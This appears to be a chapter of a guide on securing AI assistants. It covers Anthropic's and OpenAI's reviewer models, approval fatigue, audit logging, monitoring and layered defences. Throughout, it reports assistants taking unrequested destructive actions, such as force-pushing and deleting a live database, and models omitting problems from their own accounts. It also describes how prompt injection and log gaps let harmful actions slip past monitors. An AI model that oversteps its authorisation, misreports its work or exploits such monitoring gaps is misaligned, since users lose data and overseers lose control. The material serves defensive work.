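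### How often auto mode was wrong in March

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data somewhere it shouldn't go. The first column of results gives the false-block rate, and the other two give miss rates:

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
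| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks, which would cut interruptions from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless calls. But it also lets through about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage caught. A company that can tolerate more interruptions might reasonably skip the second stage for its riskiest tools.

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for everyday use, because those actions came from real sessions. It is also the least certain, since about nine misses out of 52 is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. The test also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, because it included only those that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards.

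Even a reviewer with a low false-block rate can produce mostly false alarms, because harmful actions are rare. Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful. Out of 10,000 actions, the full pipeline would stop about eight of the ten harmful ones and about 40 harmless ones. If the system sent every block to a person, five out of six would be false alarms, and the person would soon learn to approve them without checking. Letting the assistant look for another way to do the task first avoids many of these interruptions.

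In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user said "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes to the shared code. The assistant then tried a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. The request was related to the force-push but didn't authorise it. In other cases, the reviewer took one earlier approval as permission for a similar action later.

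Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits. This may be because people expect a colleague to infer some steps from a short request, and the reviewer has to judge how far that goes. A more capable model may judge better, but it still can't determine which branches the user had in mind if the user never said.

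### Auto mode against 1,053 people

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison with people. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it.

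Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and people caught only a few of the ones it missed. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. This decline is the best evidence in the study for approval fatigue, because it compares people in the same setting with the same stakes.

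The headline figure needs more caution. The testers worked in a test environment, not on code they cared about, and their mistakes had no consequences for them. A programmer who might lose a week's work could well be more careful. But people who know they are being evaluated may pay more attention than usual, in which case the true figure would be worse. The study can't separate these effects.

It also reports only how each side handled dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. A full comparison would need false-block rates on the harmless prompts from the same sessions. Auto mode had a low false-block rate in a March test, so indiscriminate blocking is unlikely to explain the result, but that test used different data and an earlier version.

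Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session's actions from 0 to 10 for the severity of the harm and, separately, for how explicitly the user had requested them. A severity score of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

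These figures cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show that one manual session in sixteen ends in serious harm. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that alone would lower its percentage. Still, the gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested. Together with the experiment, it is reasonable evidence that auto mode is safer than the way most people use approval prompts. Neither result shows that auto mode is safer than manual approval by someone who reads each command carefully, and Anthropic had said it was arguably a step back for those users.

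### How OpenAI's reviewer differs

OpenAI released its own reviewer model for Codex, called Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, where it can edit certain folders and run local commands but can't use the network. When it needs to do something outside those limits, it asks for approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the feature leaves the limits unchanged and only replaces the person who decides on each request with a separate model.

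Trębacz and colleagues argue for using a separate model to review actions because developers train the main assistant to finish tasks, which tends to make it treat a refused permission as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run, and a company can test and improve that decision separately.

In a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The user was therefore interrupted three times instead of 720, a 240-fold reduction, which is in line with OpenAI's general figure of about 200-fold.

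Auto-review therefore approves about 99% of requests, a higher share than Claude Code's users do. This is a reminder that the approval rate says little about the quality of a review. What matters is which requests it refuses, and OpenAI tested that mainly on synthetic cases:

| Test | Caught |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 90.3% |
| Prompt injection leading to untrusted code, exposed secrets or uploads | 99.3% |
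| Hard cases in MonitoringBench, a test set for monitors | 96.1% |

The prompt injection figure falls to 90.2% when the test includes destructive deletions and tampering with data. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer mostly let those cases through because they weren't serious enough, and researchers often agreed. In MonitoringBench, a run counted as caught if the reviewer would have refused at least one action in it, which is easier than catching every harmful action.

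OpenAI measured its 90.3% on overeager actions it generated for the test, while the 83% that Anthropic's reviewer caught in March came from real sessions. Synthetic cases may be more obvious, so the higher figure doesn't show that Codex is safer.

The two companies also give their reviewers different material. OpenAI's reviewer receives the assistant's visible messages and tool call results, and can make its own read-only checks, so it can find out where "job abc123" came from, which Anthropic's March design couldn't. But OpenAI's reviewer also reads text that an attacker may have written. OpenAI's testers found cases where someone could mislead it into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues say they don't expect this kind of system ever to give firm guarantees. Neither company has published a test of both designs on the same cases, so it isn't clear which trade-off is better.

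Auto-review handles repeated refusals much as auto mode does. It interrupts the assistant's turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten within the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one more try. The request then returns to the reviewer with the approval included, but the reviewer can refuse again if company policy doesn't let users override the refusal. This is stricter than a simple "allow" button and prevents one hasty approval from permitting a whole class of actions.

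The reviewer never examines actions inside the sandbox, so if a user's only copy of some important files is in a folder that Codex may edit, Codex can delete them without a review. If the sandbox is too tight, routine work keeps triggering reviews. OpenAI advises companies to widen the sandbox first, by allowing a particular folder or a narrow command, before they set the reviewer to approve more. OpenAI's own setup also has fixed network rules that allow expected destinations, block unwanted ones and require approval for unfamiliar ones.

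### Can a model learn what one user would allow?

Auto mode and Auto-review largely apply one company's idea of what is dangerous. A reviewer would be more useful if it took account of each user's preferences. For example, one officer may be happy for the assistant to move internal meetings, while another wants to approve every change. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea with phone permissions, such as whether a taxi app may read the user's contacts.

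In one study, 307 people described their attitude to privacy in a few sentences and then decided on a series of requests, producing 14,682 decisions. Six language models judged the same requests without knowing anything about the individual users. They agreed with the majority on 75% to 86% of the tasks, depending on the model. Every model allowed access when an app clearly needed it to do what the user had just asked, such as when a camera app needed the camera to take a picture.

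Individual decisions were harder to match. GPT-4o agreed with them 66.5% of the time, and giving it the person's own description raised this only to 70.4%. The effect varied widely between users, with agreement rising by 55 percentage points for one and falling by 33 for another. The description tended to raise agreement for people who held strong views and acted on them. It lowered agreement when people described themselves as cautious and then allowed nearly everything, or the reverse.

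Copying the user's decisions isn't always desirable either, because people refused only 55% of requests that had no apparent benefit or no connection with what the app was doing. When GPT-4o and a user disagreed, Groschupp and colleagues showed the user the model's reasoning, and the user switched to the model's decision in 49% of cases. Users who had first allowed access switched to refusing it about 60% of the time, while those who had first refused switched to allowing it only 27% of the time. Some of these changes may be due to persuasion, since the users had just read an argument for the model's decision.

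Groschupp and colleagues had GPT-4o allow a request only when it was fully confident, set a much lower confidence threshold for refusing, and left the remaining cases to the user. GPT-4o decided 64% of cases and never allowed anything the user had refused. But in 30% of the cases it decided, it refused something the user had allowed. People would soon turn off a check that wrongly refused so often, so a builder would probably have to send more of the refusals to the user.

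This method also needs a model whose confidence is informative. GPT-4o was more confident on questions where more people agreed, but GPT-4.1's confidence showed no such relationship. All of these results concern familiar phone apps that weren't designed to deceive the model. A company's internal systems are less familiar, so the company would need to tell the model what they do. A short statement of preferences is still worth collecting from users, but it should only make the reviewer stricter, because a user who writes "I don't mind what you change" hasn't agreed to lose the team's branches.

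### What to leave to a careful person

Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Tsai and Bagdasarian likewise expect developers to ask for confirmation before high-risk actions such as unlocking a door. Human review matters most for actions that nobody can reverse, that affect people outside the conversation, or that depend on an agreement the software can't look up. For the HR officer, these actions would include deleting a personnel file or telling a new employer the colleague's salary.

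A fixed rule should determine which actions need the user's confirmation. If the assistant or the reviewer model decides when to ask, it may misread what the user consented to and not ask. Claude Code lets users write rules that force a confirmation prompt even in auto mode, but Anthropic warns that these rules match a command as written, so the same action written another way may not trigger them. Where possible, the system that holds the data should require the confirmation.

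Systems should make few such requests. The testers' decline after 50 prompts suggests that people will give the fiftieth question of the day much less thought than the first. Asking about a whole plan before work begins may also help. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Some of those plan rejections surely reflect a preference for a different approach rather than a safety concern, but they suggest that people read the plans.

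The tester study didn't compare wordings, so advice on how to phrase an approval request is based more on the reviewer's known mistakes than on direct tests. Since those mistakes mostly come from reading vague instructions too broadly, the request should show the user's words next to the exact action. For the branches, it might read: "You asked to clean up old branches. This will permanently delete 14 branches from the team's shared server. Five contain work that exists nowhere else, and two of those belong to Priya. Delete all 14, delete only the copies on your computer, or cancel?" If a prompt shows only the command and an "approve" button, the user has to work out these details themselves.

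Ordinary code should fill in the number of branches, their owners and their location from the server's own records, because the assistant's description may repeat the mistake that makes the action dangerous. At PocketOS, the assistant was working on a problem in the test copy when it deleted the live database. If it had written its own approval request, it might well have told Crane that it was about to delete test data.

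## Logging and monitoring what the assistant does

A reviewer model lets some harmful actions through, and even a careful human reviewer sees only the few actions that a rule refers to them. Monitoring has to deal with the harmful actions that get past both. A company can be good at recording events but bad at detecting the suspicious ones or responding to them. It may keep a complete log that nobody reads, or get an accurate alert when nobody on duty knows how to stop the assistant.

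Neither logging nor a rate limit prevents excessive agency, as OWASP notes, but a cap on actions per hour buys time for someone to notice the damage. If an assistant can take at most r harmful actions an hour, and the company needs t hours to notice and stop it, the number of harmful actions N can't exceed

N = r × t

If an assistant is capped at 20 emails an hour and is stopped after half an hour, it can send at most ten emails. Halving either the cap or the response time halves that number. Neither change helps when a single action is enough to cause the harm, as at PocketOS.

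### What a useful record holds

A useful record identifies the user and the assistant, including the assistant's version. It contains the request, the documents the assistant read, each tool call with its arguments (details such as the recipient or the file name), and every permission decision and approval. It should also include refusals, because a run of them may be the earliest sign that something is wrong. Microsoft documents similar fields for its Copilot assistants. Its audit records show which files Copilot accessed, what it did with them, whether it succeeded and, if not, which policy blocked it. The records also include each file's sensitivity label and whether the system detected a prompt injection in the file.

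For the reference letter, the record might look like this:

| Time | Written by | Entry for request R-881 |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:05 | Authorisation server | Officer H-17 lets the reference assistant, version 3.2, read personnel files and send mail until 10:12:05 |
| 10:02:09 | Assistant's software | H-17 asks for a reference for employee P-204; full text stored separately |
| 10:02:12 | Personnel records | Reference assistant, acting for H-17, reads file P-204; allowed |
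| 10:02:20 | Context check | Dates and job title allowed; sick leave and disciplinary note blocked; salary referred to H-17 |
| 10:03:02 | Assistant's software | H-17 decides to leave salary out |
| 10:03:10 | Assistant's software | Call to send mail; recipient: new employer; fingerprint of the letter |
| 10:03:11 | Mail system | Reference assistant, acting for H-17, sends message M-5530 to the new employer |

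An investigator can use the shared request number to link the entries, even though four systems and the assistant's software wrote them. The fingerprint is a short code that ordinary software computes from the text. If someone later produces a letter and says it is the one the assistant sent, the investigator can compute its fingerprint and compare it with the one in the log.

Running a request again can't fill gaps in the record. The same prompt can lead an agent to different actions, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The assistant's own account isn't reliable either, since models sometimes leave out problems they ran into. The guidance recommends independent monitoring systems that compare the agent's reports with the system logs.

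That comparison is useful only if the assistant cannot edit the logs. In a hypothetical example from the guidance, an assistant that installs software updates has access broad enough to delete the firewall logs, and does so when a user asks it to clean them up. The agencies therefore advise companies to give agents no write access to logs and to require a person's approval before any log is deleted.

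They also warn that agents' logs grow large and repetitive. Each time the model runs, it receives the conversation so far, so a log that saves every prompt in full may store the same personnel file a dozen times. A company can save each document version once and refer to it by number after that.

### The privacy cost of keeping it

If the context check fails and the letter mentions the sick leave, the sick leave can also leak from any log that holds the full letter. Even when nothing goes wrong, a log of the assistant's prompt may contain most of the personnel file. The log also exposes what people ask the assistant. An employee who asks about maternity pay may not want the IT department to know.

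Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* gives two reasons to keep prompt text out of general audit logs. Any administrator could read it, and an attacker who took over an administrator's account could collect a lot of company data from one place.

The usual compromise is to keep identifiers and decisions in the main log and the text in a second store that fewer people can read. Microsoft's audit records, for example, list prompts and responses by number. Anthropic's *Access audit logs* describes a similar split, in which the exported log contains only the identifiers of chats and a company's primary owner has to export the content separately. According to Anthropic's Chinese-language FAQ, *Compliance API 常见问题*, Anthropic's feed of who did what goes back up to six years, while the chats themselves follow each customer's own retention rules. The feed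 doesn't include activity from before the customer turns it on, so a company should turn it on before launch.

The main log can store a reference to the sent message, since the mail system keeps a copy anyway. The company could delete the assistant's full prompts after, say, 30 days and keep the rest of the record for longer, though this would make some old incidents harder to investigate. If someone complained after six months, the log would still show which file the assistant read and what it sent, but not the full prompt the model had used to write the letter.

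Detailed records also create a legal risk. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* reports the law firm Redgrave's warning that if a record shows Copilot opened a file, the other side in a lawsuit may demand that file as potentially relevant. This is a reason to involve lawyers in setting retention periods, but a poor reason not to record file access at all, because the company then couldn't tell the departing colleague who had seen their file.

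### How OpenAI uses Codex's logs

The security software that companies already run on their staff's computers can report that a program started, a file changed or something tried to open a network connection, but not what the user wanted. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described how it uses Codex's logs to provide that information.

Codex can export logs of users' prompts, approval decisions, tool call results, its use of Model Context Protocol servers, and each network connection the rules allowed or refused. Suppose security software raises an alert because Codex has downloaded and run an unfamiliar program. From the alert alone, this could be an attack. The Codex log might show that the developer asked for that program by name and approved the download a minute earlier, or that the developer had only asked Codex to fix a spelling mistake.

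At OpenAI, a separate AI agent first reviews the original request, the tool activity, the approvals and any network decisions. It passes its analysis to the security team, which uses it to separate expected behaviour and honest mistakes from activity that needs escalating. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the agent's analysis is right. The agent also reads tool results, so prompt injection could mislead it. It is therefore sensible to leave the decision with people, at least for serious alerts.

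Prompt logging is optional, and OpenAI's published configuration turns it on. A company that leaves it off for privacy reasons will lose the log entry most useful for explaining an alert. It could instead store prompts separately and let investigators open only those linked to an alert.

OpenAI also uses the logs to see how often the sandbox blocks Codex or makes it ask for approval. This helps with the approval fatigue described earlier, because the logs show which rules repeatedly interrupt people over the same harmless command.

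### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's assistants make 100,000 tool calls a day and ten of them are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest, as auto mode did in the March test. It raises nine real alerts and about 400 false ones (0.4% of 99,990), so about one alert in 45 is real.

In general, if a share p of calls is harmful, the monitor catches a share d of those and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the share of alerts that are real is

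pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Harmful calls are so rare here that the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Catching all ten harmful calls would add one real alert a day, while halving the false alarms would remove 200 alerts.

Reading 409 alerts at five minutes each takes 34 hours, more than a full working day for four people. Each person would find about two real problems, and they would probably tire of checking, as people do with approval prompts. The company can reduce this workload in several ways.

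Ordinary code can rank alerts by severity, putting deleting live data or sending files outside the company above reading a calendar. For example, eight of the nine real alerts might rank as severe, along with 60 of the false ones.

Grouping alerts by session then sends related ones to the same reviewer. One confused assistant may set off five alerts in a row, which are easier to understand together than separately. We assume the 68 severe alerts come from 25 sessions, three of which are harmful.

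Finally, a second reviewer, which could be a model like OpenAI's triage agent, can read the log of each session and clear the obviously harmless ones. Assume it clears 18 of the 22 harmless sessions and passes on all three harmful ones. If a person needs five minutes for a single alert and ten for a session, the day looks like this:

| What people read | Number | Real | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every alert | 409 alerts | 9 alerts | 34 hours |
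| Severe alerts only | 68 alerts | 8 alerts | 5.7 hours |
| Severe alerts grouped by session | 25 sessions | 3 sessions | 4.2 hours |
| Sessions left after a second review | 7 sessions | 3 sessions | 1.2 hours |

One person can now do the work in a morning, and nearly half of what they read is real. But each step can also miss a harmful call or delay its review. The monitor missed one, and the ranking put another among 341 alerts that nobody may read for days. The second reviewer will make mistakes too. If it wrongly cleared each harmful session 10% of the time, it would miss at least one of the three on about 27% of days.

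Ranking by type of action is particularly likely to miss disclosures. Sending a reference to a new employer is routine, so a letter that mentions sick leave would rank low unless the ranking also used the context check's findings. Grouping by session can also hide a burst of references from one account if each is sent in a new session, so the company has to group by account too.

Reviewers won't learn how much the monitor misses by reading random calls. Once the monitor has flagged its 409 calls, one harmful call remains among about 99,600, so a reviewer could read a thousand every day for months without finding one. It takes much less work to run known harmful calls through the monitor in a test copy of the system and count how many it flags.

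### File access missing from Copilot's log

A monitor can only flag what reaches the log. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training company, noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the access appearing in the audit log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that a user could cause this deliberately, but that it could also happen by chance, as it did when Korman was trying to generate ordinary log entries for a product test. Another researcher, Michael Bargury, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

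Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told Korman it would release the full fix on 17 August. Office 365 IT Pros later repeated the kind of request that had left no trace and found the file listed in the audit record.

Korman could see that entries were missing but couldn't see the code behind them, so the exact cause is uncertain. When Copilot reads a file for someone, the log shows a Copilot interaction, and SharePoint, which stores the file, doesn't add its usual entry for opening it. Pistachio considers this correct, since it would be odd to record that the user had opened the file directly. But if the Copilot record omits the file, there is no ordinary file-access entry to show that it was read.

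A safer design would have the system that serves the data log every release, naming both the user and the assistant. This meets Korman's objection, and a delegated token can supply both names. The entry would exist whatever the assistant writes or leaves out. When an assistant uses retrieval, the text often comes from a search index rather than the original file store, so the index has to write the entry. The assistant's software should still keep its own log, because the file store has no record of the user's request.

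### Testing the log

Microsoft had another logging gap in Copilot Studio, its tool for building custom assistants. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that in August 2025, the tool did not log four kinds of administrative change that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged: changing how users sign in to an assistant, changing its detailed activity logging, sharing it with other people and publishing a new version. Someone with editing rights could therefore have opened an assistant to anonymous users, or turned off the recording of its conversations, without leaving a record of the change.

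Datadog reported the gap on 2 September, and Microsoft had fixed it by 5 October. Datadog retested that month and found all four kinds of entry, but in its November test the entries for sign-in and for activity logging were missing. One of the two came back intermittently in January. In March, Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the problem, but Datadog still saw it.

Companies have to test their logs regularly, because one that had tested only once, in October, would have concluded that its log was complete. Datadog Security Labs used a method that is easy to copy. Its researchers created an assistant, made each change that the documentation described as logged, waited 24 hours for delayed entries to arrive and compared the log with what they had done. For the reference assistant, a scheduled test could open a dummy personnel file, try to open a forbidden one, send a letter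 to a test address and change a permission, then raise an alarm if any entry was missing.

The test should check that the entries appear where the monitoring team would look, because they can also be lost in transit. Graslie (2026), in *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You*, warns that Copilot's audit activity silently drops out of the feed to other security tools if nobody has subscribed to one category. By default, one commonly used table contains only about 40% of the activity in Microsoft's main audit log, and nothing in it indicates that the rest is missing.

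Coverage can also differ between products from the same company. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announces that customers can now retrieve prompts, responses and tool activity from both products through the interface they already use for chats. The trial version leaves out Claude Code on the web and sessions run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. An employee who switches to one of these excluded versions could, without knowing it, leave a gap in their employer's records.

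### How much companies can see

The security company Illumio published a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). In the survey, 70% of organisations said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes (Zorz, October 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*).

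The 70% of organisations that have given AI new authority have dropped approval for some things, but not necessarily for everything. At least 21% of all the organisations must be in both this group and the 51% that can't say they can audit everything, because the two percentages add up to 121%.

The wording of the question makes a large difference to the results. Zorz reports that 84% of respondents said yes to the broader question of whether they have visibility into how AI systems access data. Other surveys asked different questions. Pogorelec's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026) takes the figure in its title from Palo Alto Networks, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) puts the share that can't clearly tell AI agents from humans at 68%.

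Illumio and Palo Alto Networks sell products for this problem, and all of these figures are people's opinions of their own systems. The true situation could be worse or better than the figures suggest. For example, in July 2025, a security chief who relied on Microsoft's audit log could have sincerely but mistakenly said that it showed every file Copilot opened.

### Stopping the assistant and repairing the damage

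Someone has to act on a real alert, and the response is often slow. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 600 heads of security, run by the security company Trellix, in which detecting and responding to insider risks from AI agents took 15 hours on average. An assistant limited to 20 emails an hour could send 300 in that time.

**Pausing the session** is the fastest step, and software can do it without waiting for a person. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that trigger alerts or pauses and automatically cut an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Because of the base rates in the example above, pausing on every alert could interrupt up to 400 harmless sessions a day, while pausing only on severe alerts would interrupt 22. A pause does little harm if the user can resume the session after a check, so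 22 seems acceptable. The pause also has to cover any subagents, or they may continue the work.

Next, the company should revoke the assistant's access and refresh tokens, because they may still work outside the paused session, and replace any long-lived key the assistant could have read. A revoked access token may keep working until it expires, so the records and mail systems should also block the assistant by name. Before restarting or deleting the assistant, the company should save its session and logs, which may be the only evidence of what happened.

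Undoing changes is easiest when the systems kept the old versions, as with Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions. The log must also distinguish the assistant's changes from the officer's, or the company can't reverse one without the other. If the assistant wrongly edited 30 personnel files on Monday and the officer corrected five of them by hand on Tuesday, restoring Monday morning's copy would erase the officer's corrections. Many companies haven't tried any of this under pressure. In a study by Economist Enterprise and the data company Rubrik, carried by AAP, 73% of organisations had defined the minimum they would need to keep running, but fewer than half of those organisations tested it regularly.

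An email can't be undone in the same way. If a letter mentioning the sick leave has reached the new employer, the officer can ask the recipient to delete it and confirm the deletion, but can't make them forget about the sick leave.

The company then has to tell the people affected. Depending on the country and the type of data, the law may require it to notify a regulator and the colleague within a set time. Even where it doesn't, the colleague has good reason to know, since they may want to explain the absence to the new employer themselves. With a complete log, the company can tell the colleague which details went to whom and when. Without one, it may have to warn everyone whose file the assistant could have opened.

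Microsoft decided not to tell customers about the gap in Copilot's log. It told Korman that it wouldn't issue a CVE, a public identifier for a security flaw, because the fix would reach customers automatically. Pistachio objects that some customers, such as those that handle medical records, rely on the log to meet legal duties. The objection is convincing, because customers needed to know that a missing entry from before the fix doesn't prove that nobody read the file.

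The agencies advise companies to test their response procedures, and the reference assistant would be well suited to such a test. A manager could have it send a letter containing invented sick leave details to a test address, then time how long the team takes to notice, pause the session, cancel the tokens and work out from the log whose information went where.

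## Combining the layers and measuring what each adds

A drill like that tests only the response team. The company also has to decide how far to rely on each layer and whether it prevents enough harm to justify its delays and false blocks.

### Which layer to build first

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise builders to use a deterministic control wherever they can state the rule outside the model, and to leave the rest to checks that depend on a model's judgement. They say that text from an untrusted source may supply evidence or a draft, but should never authorise an action by itself.

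For the reference assistant, the builder starts by removing abilities the task doesn't need. The assistant gets no tool for editing records and no web browser, and its mail tool can send only to the address on the officer's form. Next, the builder makes the records system enforce the officer's permissions in code. The builder then adds context checks, which keep the sick leave out of the letter and compare each action with the officer's request. The builder adds monitoring last, for whatever gets past the other layers.

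Removing unneeded tools comes first because nobody can misuse a tool the assistant doesn't have, however persuasive an email is. It also leaves fewer cases for the later layers to handle. The layers are ranked by how much the builder should rely on them, but logging should still start with the first trial so that the builder can see which tools the task uses and which can be removed.

Some evidence supports starting this way. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) compares several defences against prompt injection on the same 76 tasks. In one defence, a model reads the task description and picks the relevant tools before the assistant starts. Attacks then succeeded 6.5% of the time, and the assistant completed 69.7% of harmless tasks, against 67.1% with no defence. With a classifier that looks for planted instructions, attacks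 succeeded a similar 7.9% of the time, but the assistant completed only 42.1% of harmless tasks. Repeating the user's request in the prompt raised completion to 82.9%, but 25.4% of attacks still succeeded.

Limiting the choice of tools can't prevent misuse of a tool that the task needs. The reference assistant has to send mail, so a planted instruction could still change the recipient. *ToolFence* (2026) uses Llama 3.3 70B to test a system that also checks the details of each call. The full system cut the attack success rate from 45.4% to 5.1%, and the assistant completed slightly more tasks under attack than it did without the defence. Switching off one component at a time showed that the security came from checking details such as the recipient. Permissions granted during the task kept the assistant useful, and two other components only saved time. For the officer's assistant, this supports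 fixing the recipient's address as well as the choice of tool.

The layers use different information and leave different gaps:

| Layer | Information it uses | What it decides | What it can't catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing abilities | The task, before work starts | Which tools and destinations are available | Misuse of a tool the task needs |
| Permissions | The user, the assistant and the resource | Whether this user may read or change it through this assistant | Harmful use of access the user really has |
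| Context check on disclosures | The recipient, the purpose and the outgoing text | Whether the information suits them | Reworded facts, or a false context |
| Context check on actions | The request and the proposed action | Whether the user authorised it | Actions that skip the check, or harm spread over several innocent-looking steps |
| Monitoring | The logs from the other layers | Whether to pause, revoke access or investigate | A single fast, irreversible action, or anything missing from the log |

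Actions that skip a check are easy to overlook. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of Claude Code's auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a significantly higher miss rate than the 17% Anthropic had reported. Much of the difference came from file edits, which auto mode allows inside the project folder without sending them to the reviewer model. A builder can find such gaps before testing by listing every way the assistant could cause one harmful result, such as a deleted personnel file.

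Which controls to add first also depends on the product. For an assistant that reads documents, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang start with access control before retrieval. They start with a sandbox for a coding assistant, and with narrower tools and human confirmation for an assistant that handles mail.

### Willison's case against the combination

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", thinks some assistants shouldn't exist, whatever checks surround them. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three abilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to content an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out.

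A model can't reliably identify the source of its instructions, so anyone who can put text in its input may be able to direct it. If the model also has access to private data, an attacker can direct it to fetch that data, and if it can communicate externally, the attacker can receive the data. Removing the untrusted text, the access to private data or the external communication prevents the theft. External communication is broader than it seems, because any tool that can make a web request can send data out.

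The reference assistant has all three abilities, since it reads the personnel file and the new employer's email and can send mail. This is easy to fix by having the officer enter the employer's address on a form, so that the assistant never has to read the email. But an assistant whose job is to answer outside mail using company records needs all three, and on Willison's view the company shouldn't build it.

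Vendors sell filters for this situation, often claiming that they stop 95% of attacks. Willison calls that "very much a failing grade" for web security. An attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, fourteen attempts would give better than even odds of at least one success.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* turns the idea into a design rule that an agent should have at most two of the three properties within a session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Meta widens the third property to include changing things as well as communicating externally. The rule is easier to follow because it applies to each session separately, so the same product could read strangers' mail in one session and send references in another. This works only if the assistant carries no text from the first session into the second, which rules out some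 kinds of long-term memory.

The case for adding checks starts from the fact that people want and already use assistants with all three abilities. A coding assistant, for example, reads private code, consults public web pages and uploads its work. Anthropic argues that its defences compound in this setting because a planted instruction must first get past a scan of incoming text and then cause an action that the reviewer model, which hasn't read the planted text, accepts as safe and in line with the user's request.

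In his August 2026 reply to Anthropic, Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people for approval every few steps. But he notes that it missed 11% of dangerous commands in the tester study, and he wants more independent confirmation that it resists attacks. He would still rather run agents that can't reach anything harmful.

The two sides partly address different risks. Willison's rule is meant to prevent theft by an attacker, and it is the stronger defence against that because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement. It doesn't prevent overeager actions. PocketOS lost its database with no attacker and no planted text, and an assistant with only access to private data and the power to change things would have satisfied Meta's rule. A company should separate the three abilities wherever the job allows, certainly for personnel files, but even then it needs checks on actions.

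### What a second check adds

Anthropic's claim that layers compound is one a company can measure. Suppose the first layer misses a share m₁ of harmful actions, and the second layer misses a share c of the ones the first has missed. The share that gets past both is

M = m₁ × c

People often estimate how often both layers will miss a harmful action by multiplying their overall miss rates. This is valid only if the misses are independent, meaning that the second layer's miss rate is the same on harmful actions the first layer missed as on harmful actions in general.

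The tester study, in which people and auto mode judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands, provides the numbers for an example. Anthropic reports that the reviewer model blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers blocked six that the model allowed. The other entries follow by subtraction:

| | Model blocked | Model missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
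| Tester missed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

On its own, the model missed 116 commands, or 11.0%. The testers missed 110 of those 116, so c is 94.8% and the joint miss rate is 0.110 × 0.948, or 10.4%. Multiplying the overall miss rates of 11.0% and 86.4% would have predicted a joint miss rate of 9.5%.

The difference is small overall but large relative to what the testers contributed. They caught 13.6% of all the commands but only 5% of those the model missed. If their misses had been independent of the model's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the model missed. They caught six, less than half the expected number.

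A count of six is compatible with people catching anywhere from about 2% to 11% of the model's misses, so the shortfall is probably real but its size is uncertain. The testers also didn't know that a model was judging the same commands. Someone who knew might read less carefully, and the second check would then add even less.

The joint miss rate is the same whichever layer comes first, but the gain from adding a layer depends on what is already there. Adding the model to a person cuts misses from 86.4% to 10.4%, while the reverse cuts them from 11.0% to 10.4% and requires someone to answer every prompt.

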